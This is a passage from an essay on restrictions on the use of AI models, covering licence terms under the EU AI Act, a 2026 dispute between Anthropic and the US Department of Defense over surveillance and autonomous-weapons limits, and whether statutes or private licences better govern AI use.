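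The guidelines appear to allow some narrow, proportionate terms that address serious risks to safety or fundamental rights. A ban on using a model to identify people covertly in public might therefore be acceptable, even though a ban on large competitors is not. A broad list of forbidden uses like BigScience's would be harder to defend because it mixes grave harms with vague ones such as disparagement.

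Losing the exemption is unlikely to change what the leading developers do, because the exemption doesn't cover models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models have to do the paperwork whether or not they restrict use, so the exemption gives only developers of smaller models, which are generally less dangerous, a reason to drop restrictions.

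### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A signed contract avoids many of the weaknesses of a public licence, but a powerful customer may still reject its limits. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded terms permitting any lawful use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree.

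Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the defence department six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which limits defence contractors' use of its products. The government normally reserves that designation for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted the wording about all lawful purposes, but said that existing law and its own technical controls ruled out the same two uses.

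Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute, and scheduled an expedited hearing for May. The two rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but able to supply other agencies while the cases continued.

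Anthropic never agreed to drop its limits, but they did much less to restrict the department, which could turn to a competitor the same day. Even a clear agreement between a determined developer and an identifiable customer didn't solve the problem of substitutes. The department would have had a harder choice if several leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, but developers who coordinate their terms may face problems under competition law.

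The dispute also shows that a government can punish a supplier in ways that an ordinary customer can't. A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could take its business elsewhere, but it couldn't discourage other companies from using Claude. A smaller developer that depended on government work might well have given in, and other suppliers will have noticed the consequences of Anthropic's refusal.

Releasing the weights publicly would have given Anthropic even less influence. The department could have kept its copy and used it as it liked, and Anthropic would have had to ask an American court to stop the American military. With hosted access, a provider can at least decline to supply the next version of the model.

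### Norms, statutes and freedom of use

Supporters of Responsible AI Licences argue that a restriction is worth having even if no court ever enforces it, because it gives notice of what the developer considers unacceptable and can become a professional norm when thousands of licences include it. This argument is fairly strong for companies with lawyers. An engineer who objects to her employer's plan to profile job applicants can point to the licence, which carries more weight than her own discomfort. The argument is much weaker for the many users who never see the licence.

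The same supporters could add that licences encourage openness, because some worried researchers would otherwise publish nothing. But a licence increases the risk if one of its clauses reassures a developer enough to release a model it would otherwise have kept private, and then fails to stop the people the developer was worried about.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones than have each company do it in its terms. They see advantages in many of those terms being unenforceable, because private terms can discourage good-faith research and protect developers from competition. They accept that developers would then have fewer tools against misuse. A statute can bind people who never accepted a licence and make exceptions for researchers, and a prosecutor can enforce it without having to prove lost licence fees.

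The dispute with the defence department is a problem for this view. The department wanted permission for any *lawful* use, and Anthropic was concerned about surveillance partly because the law hadn't been updated to address what AI makes possible. A government can, for example, buy location records that data brokers sell openly and have a model assemble them into a detailed picture of someone's life. When the government wants to do something the legislature hasn't forbidden, a supplier's refusal may be the only obstacle. That is a reason to keep private limits available in contracts with powerful customers, even if statutes are better for everyone else.

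Open-source advocates object to use restrictions in principle, because they want everyone to be free to run a program for any purpose and prefer laws against harmful conduct to limits on tools. They also have a good practical case, because a developer writing a licence can't foresee who will need the model. A broad ban on military use, for example, could stop an army hospital from translating patients' notes. The Hugging Face investigation is a more serious example, since a defender needed a model that would discuss an attack in detail.

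Their argument is less reassuring for a model that would enable thousands of people to shut down a hospital. The people who would do so are the least likely to respect a licence, so a use restriction wouldn't make publishing the model much safer. The developer would have to weaken the model before publishing it, give defenders a long head start, or keep the weights private.
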